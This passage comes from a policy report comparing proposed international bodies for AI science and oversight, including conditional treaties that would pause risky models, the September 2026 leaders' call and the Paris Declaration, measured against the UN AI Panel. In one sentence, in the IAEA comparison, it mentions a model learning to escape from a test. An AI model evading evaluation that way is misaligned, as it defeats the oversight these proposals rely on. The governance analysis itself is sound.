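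Bommasani gives two narrow topics as examples: which tests of AI models scientists should trust, and how a law should decide which models it covers, since scientists disagree about limits based on computing power. Agreement on testing could have legal effects even if no government approved a report. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art" but doesn't specify them. If thousands of researchers endorsed a list of methods, a company that ignored it would have trouble defending its own tests.

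Bommasani argues that people who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on how to measure things, though many AI researchers would say their field is too divided to reach a consensus. For instance, experts dispute how dangerous it is to release models that anyone can download, but many agree on measuring how much danger a release adds to what people could already do without it.

Company influence is harder to deal with. Bommasani acknowledges that the AI industry pays for much of NeurIPS, sends many of its attendees and has people in its leadership. He thinks the conference can manage this influence much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But those rules only stop people from judging the work of colleagues or collaborators. They wouldn't help if the companies funding the conference all preferred the same answer, or if a survey of attendees counted hundreds of employees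 from one firm. A working group could limit how many members each company had and publish survey results by type of employer.

He also disagrees with Pouget and colleagues about whether several bodies are better than one, because he thinks parallel efforts can fragment a consensus. Separate groups can confuse governments, but if they reach the same conclusion independently, it deserves more trust. The bigger practical weakness is that governments have no part in the process, so they have little reason to listen.

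### Panels inside a treaty

Some researchers want a treaty that would limit the development of advanced AI, with scientists helping to apply it. Putting a panel inside a treaty doesn't make its findings binding unless the treaty requires governments to act when the scientists reach a particular finding. The ozone treaty's panels only advise, and the whaling commission set aside its scientists' work even though its treaty required decisions based on science.

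In the conditional treaty that Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend, it would. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Their system would work in three steps:

1. An international network of AI safety institutes sets a threshold for the computing power used in training. Development above the threshold comes under the treaty.
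2. The institutes or other public bodies test each such model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings.
3. If the institutes decide that the model poses an unacceptable risk, governments ensure that its development pauses.

The institutes would therefore be regulators as well as scientists. Their finding would trigger a duty, much as American fishery councils can't set catch limits above those their scientists recommend, so the institutes would no longer be a non-binding panel. The treaty would ideally also cover military AI and, according to the proposal, would be effective only if both the United States and China took part.

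The plan is weakest when the tests are inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But they require a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. Many models would meet neither standard. The paper reports that tests can't certify a model as safe, and that a model can pass a test for a dangerous ability without being dangerous. For example, a model that answers hard biology questions may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. The treaty would need a default for inconclusive results, and the choice between pausing and continuing is political.

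The network would also have to settle which institutes assess which models. An institute may be able to get full access only to models from its own country, so the American and Chinese institutes would each judge their own country's models. The southern bluefin tuna commission had a similar problem when its members' own scientists assessed the stock. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution carry out inspections, which would reduce suspicion. They also want the institutes to accept one another's results, but their outline doesn't cover how the network would decide if its members disagreed.

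Treaty proposals also differ on the threshold. Those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating at between 10^21 and 10^25 computing operations, a 10,000-fold range. Most would involve regular revisions.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes further. Under its first article, countries would promise not to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Because nobody knows which advance would produce it, they would also avoid activities that "materially advance" towards it. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to the chips and factories needed to build it.

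Here the duty applies from the start, without requiring a scientific finding. But someone would have to decide which research materially advances towards superintelligence, and that is partly a scientific question. A panel that answered it would be deciding what the law prohibited, so companies and governments would have strong reasons to fight over who sat on it.

The main objection to both treaties is that the countries with the most computing power would give up the most by joining. Scholefield and colleagues recognise that public attitudes may have to change first and suggest building support through mandatory reporting of AI incidents. The hacking incidents of 2026 were the kind of evidence they had in mind. Some governments responded with a joint statement rather than a treaty.

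### The September 2026 call for a new institution

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on the most capable AI models. News reports, including enikos.gr's *AI* in Greece, described it as a declaration by 22 countries. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders signed it, but they represent 20 countries because two are from Finland and one heads the European Commission.

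The signatories called on companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They called on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious request was for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

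Requiring governments to meet if a model crossed a threshold, without requiring them to agree on anything, would fall between advice and a binding rule. A meeting called because of a specific event would still be harder to ignore than a yearly report. Tuna commissions use similar rules agreed in advance, but theirs include a formula that settles the outcome.

According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement creates no agency, sets no thresholds and is not binding. It also doesn't specify who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

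Stubb would prefer an institution within the UN framework, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. According to enikos.gr, he told Politico that governments should leave this open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because it involves the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 would take up the work.

The IAEA comparison works better for computing power than for what models can do. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and they could count AI chips, which come from few factories and run in large data centres. But they can't tell from outside a building whether a model has learned to escape from a test. An institution that acts on capability thresholds would therefore need access to the models themselves, which companies guard more closely than the number of chips they own.

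Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that the EU and the United States could already act by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, and by making developers liable. The IAEA's history supports his point about time, since President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953 and it didn't start work until July 1957, even though both superpowers backed it. Enforcing current law is quicker, but governments can do that while they negotiate.

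More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. To work around the absence of the two AI powers, LaForge and Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, could let AI companies sell in their markets only if the companies accept testing and independent audits. The threat to close Japan's market to Atlantic bluefin tuna shows that countries can use access to buyers to put pressure on producers. But companies could withhold their best models from these countries, which would then have to decide whether to do without them.

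On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in a remote meeting that France organised. Five of the governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had signed the September call at its launch. The other four were Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google, Meta or any Chinese firm.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) cites the September call but is less ambitious about institutions. Its signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and what it might cover, but didn't mention capability thresholds. The September leaders had wanted mandatory testing, whereas the developers in Paris promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices. Companies had to accept the Paris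 wording, which probably explains part of the difference. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions.

The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The UN AI Panel currently has to compare tests that each company designed and reported in its own way. If the repository works, the Panel could compare models from several companies without new powers. It would still lack the results that companies considered sensitive, which often concern dangerous abilities.

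### What the UN AI Panel has in common with each design

In the table, a tick marks a feature that the UN AI Panel also has.

| Design | Who appoints | Who approves the text | Speed | Access to data | Link to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC model, 2023 | Scientific leaders, from nominations | Governments, by consensus | Six to seven years | Published research ✓ | No duty to respond ✓ |
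| Two reports, 2024: UN report | The UN and its members | Governments | Several years | Wide, including the expert report | Governments help to write it |
| Two reports, 2024: expert report | Host organisation | The experts ✓ | At least yearly ✓ | Company data through intermediaries | Contributes to the UN report |
| Council of 40 governments, 2025 | Secretary-General proposes ✓, council approves | Council, by two-thirds if necessary | Yearly ✓ and six-monthly | Some experts with industry ties ✓ | Release in time for the Global Dialogue ✓ |
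| Scientific conference, 2025 | The conference | Researchers ✓ | Yearly session, year-round work | Published research ✓ and surveys | None, unless a law relies on expert opinion |
| Conditional treaty, 2025 | Governments, through safety institutes | The institutes | During each model's development | Inside access to models | Governments must pause a model with unacceptable risk |
| September 2026 institution | Undecided | Undecided | When a model crosses a threshold | Verification, by undecided means | Governments meet |

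The UN AI Panel most resembles the design with a council of 40 governments. The Secretary-General draws up the list of members, the annual report is published for the Global Dialogue, and thematic briefs serve as the special reports. The proposal by Morse and colleagues may not be the reason for the resemblance, because it built on a draft that the negotiators had published that March. The panel differs from the proposal in that the General Assembly, with all 193 governments, appoints the members instead of a council of 40, and no government can add a footnote.

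The Panel also lacks the separate committee of experts without industry ties that Morse and colleagues wanted to write the annual report. Five of the Panel's 40 members work for large technology companies, a slightly smaller share than the three in 15 to 20 that their design would have allowed in each working group.

The 2024 plan's division of labour has partly come about. The International AI Safety Report concentrates on advanced AI, while the UN AI Panel covers a much wider range of subjects. But both depend mostly on published evidence. The trusted intermediary for company data doesn't exist yet, although the Paris repository could do some of its work.

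The UN AI Panel's mandate has no equivalent of the treaty's duty to pause a model or the September call's duty to meet. The General Assembly could, for example, allow the co-chairs to request a special session when the Panel finds that a serious new danger has emerged, without letting governments edit the Panel's text. Governments would then have to decide in advance what counts as serious, or trust the Panel to use this right sparingly.
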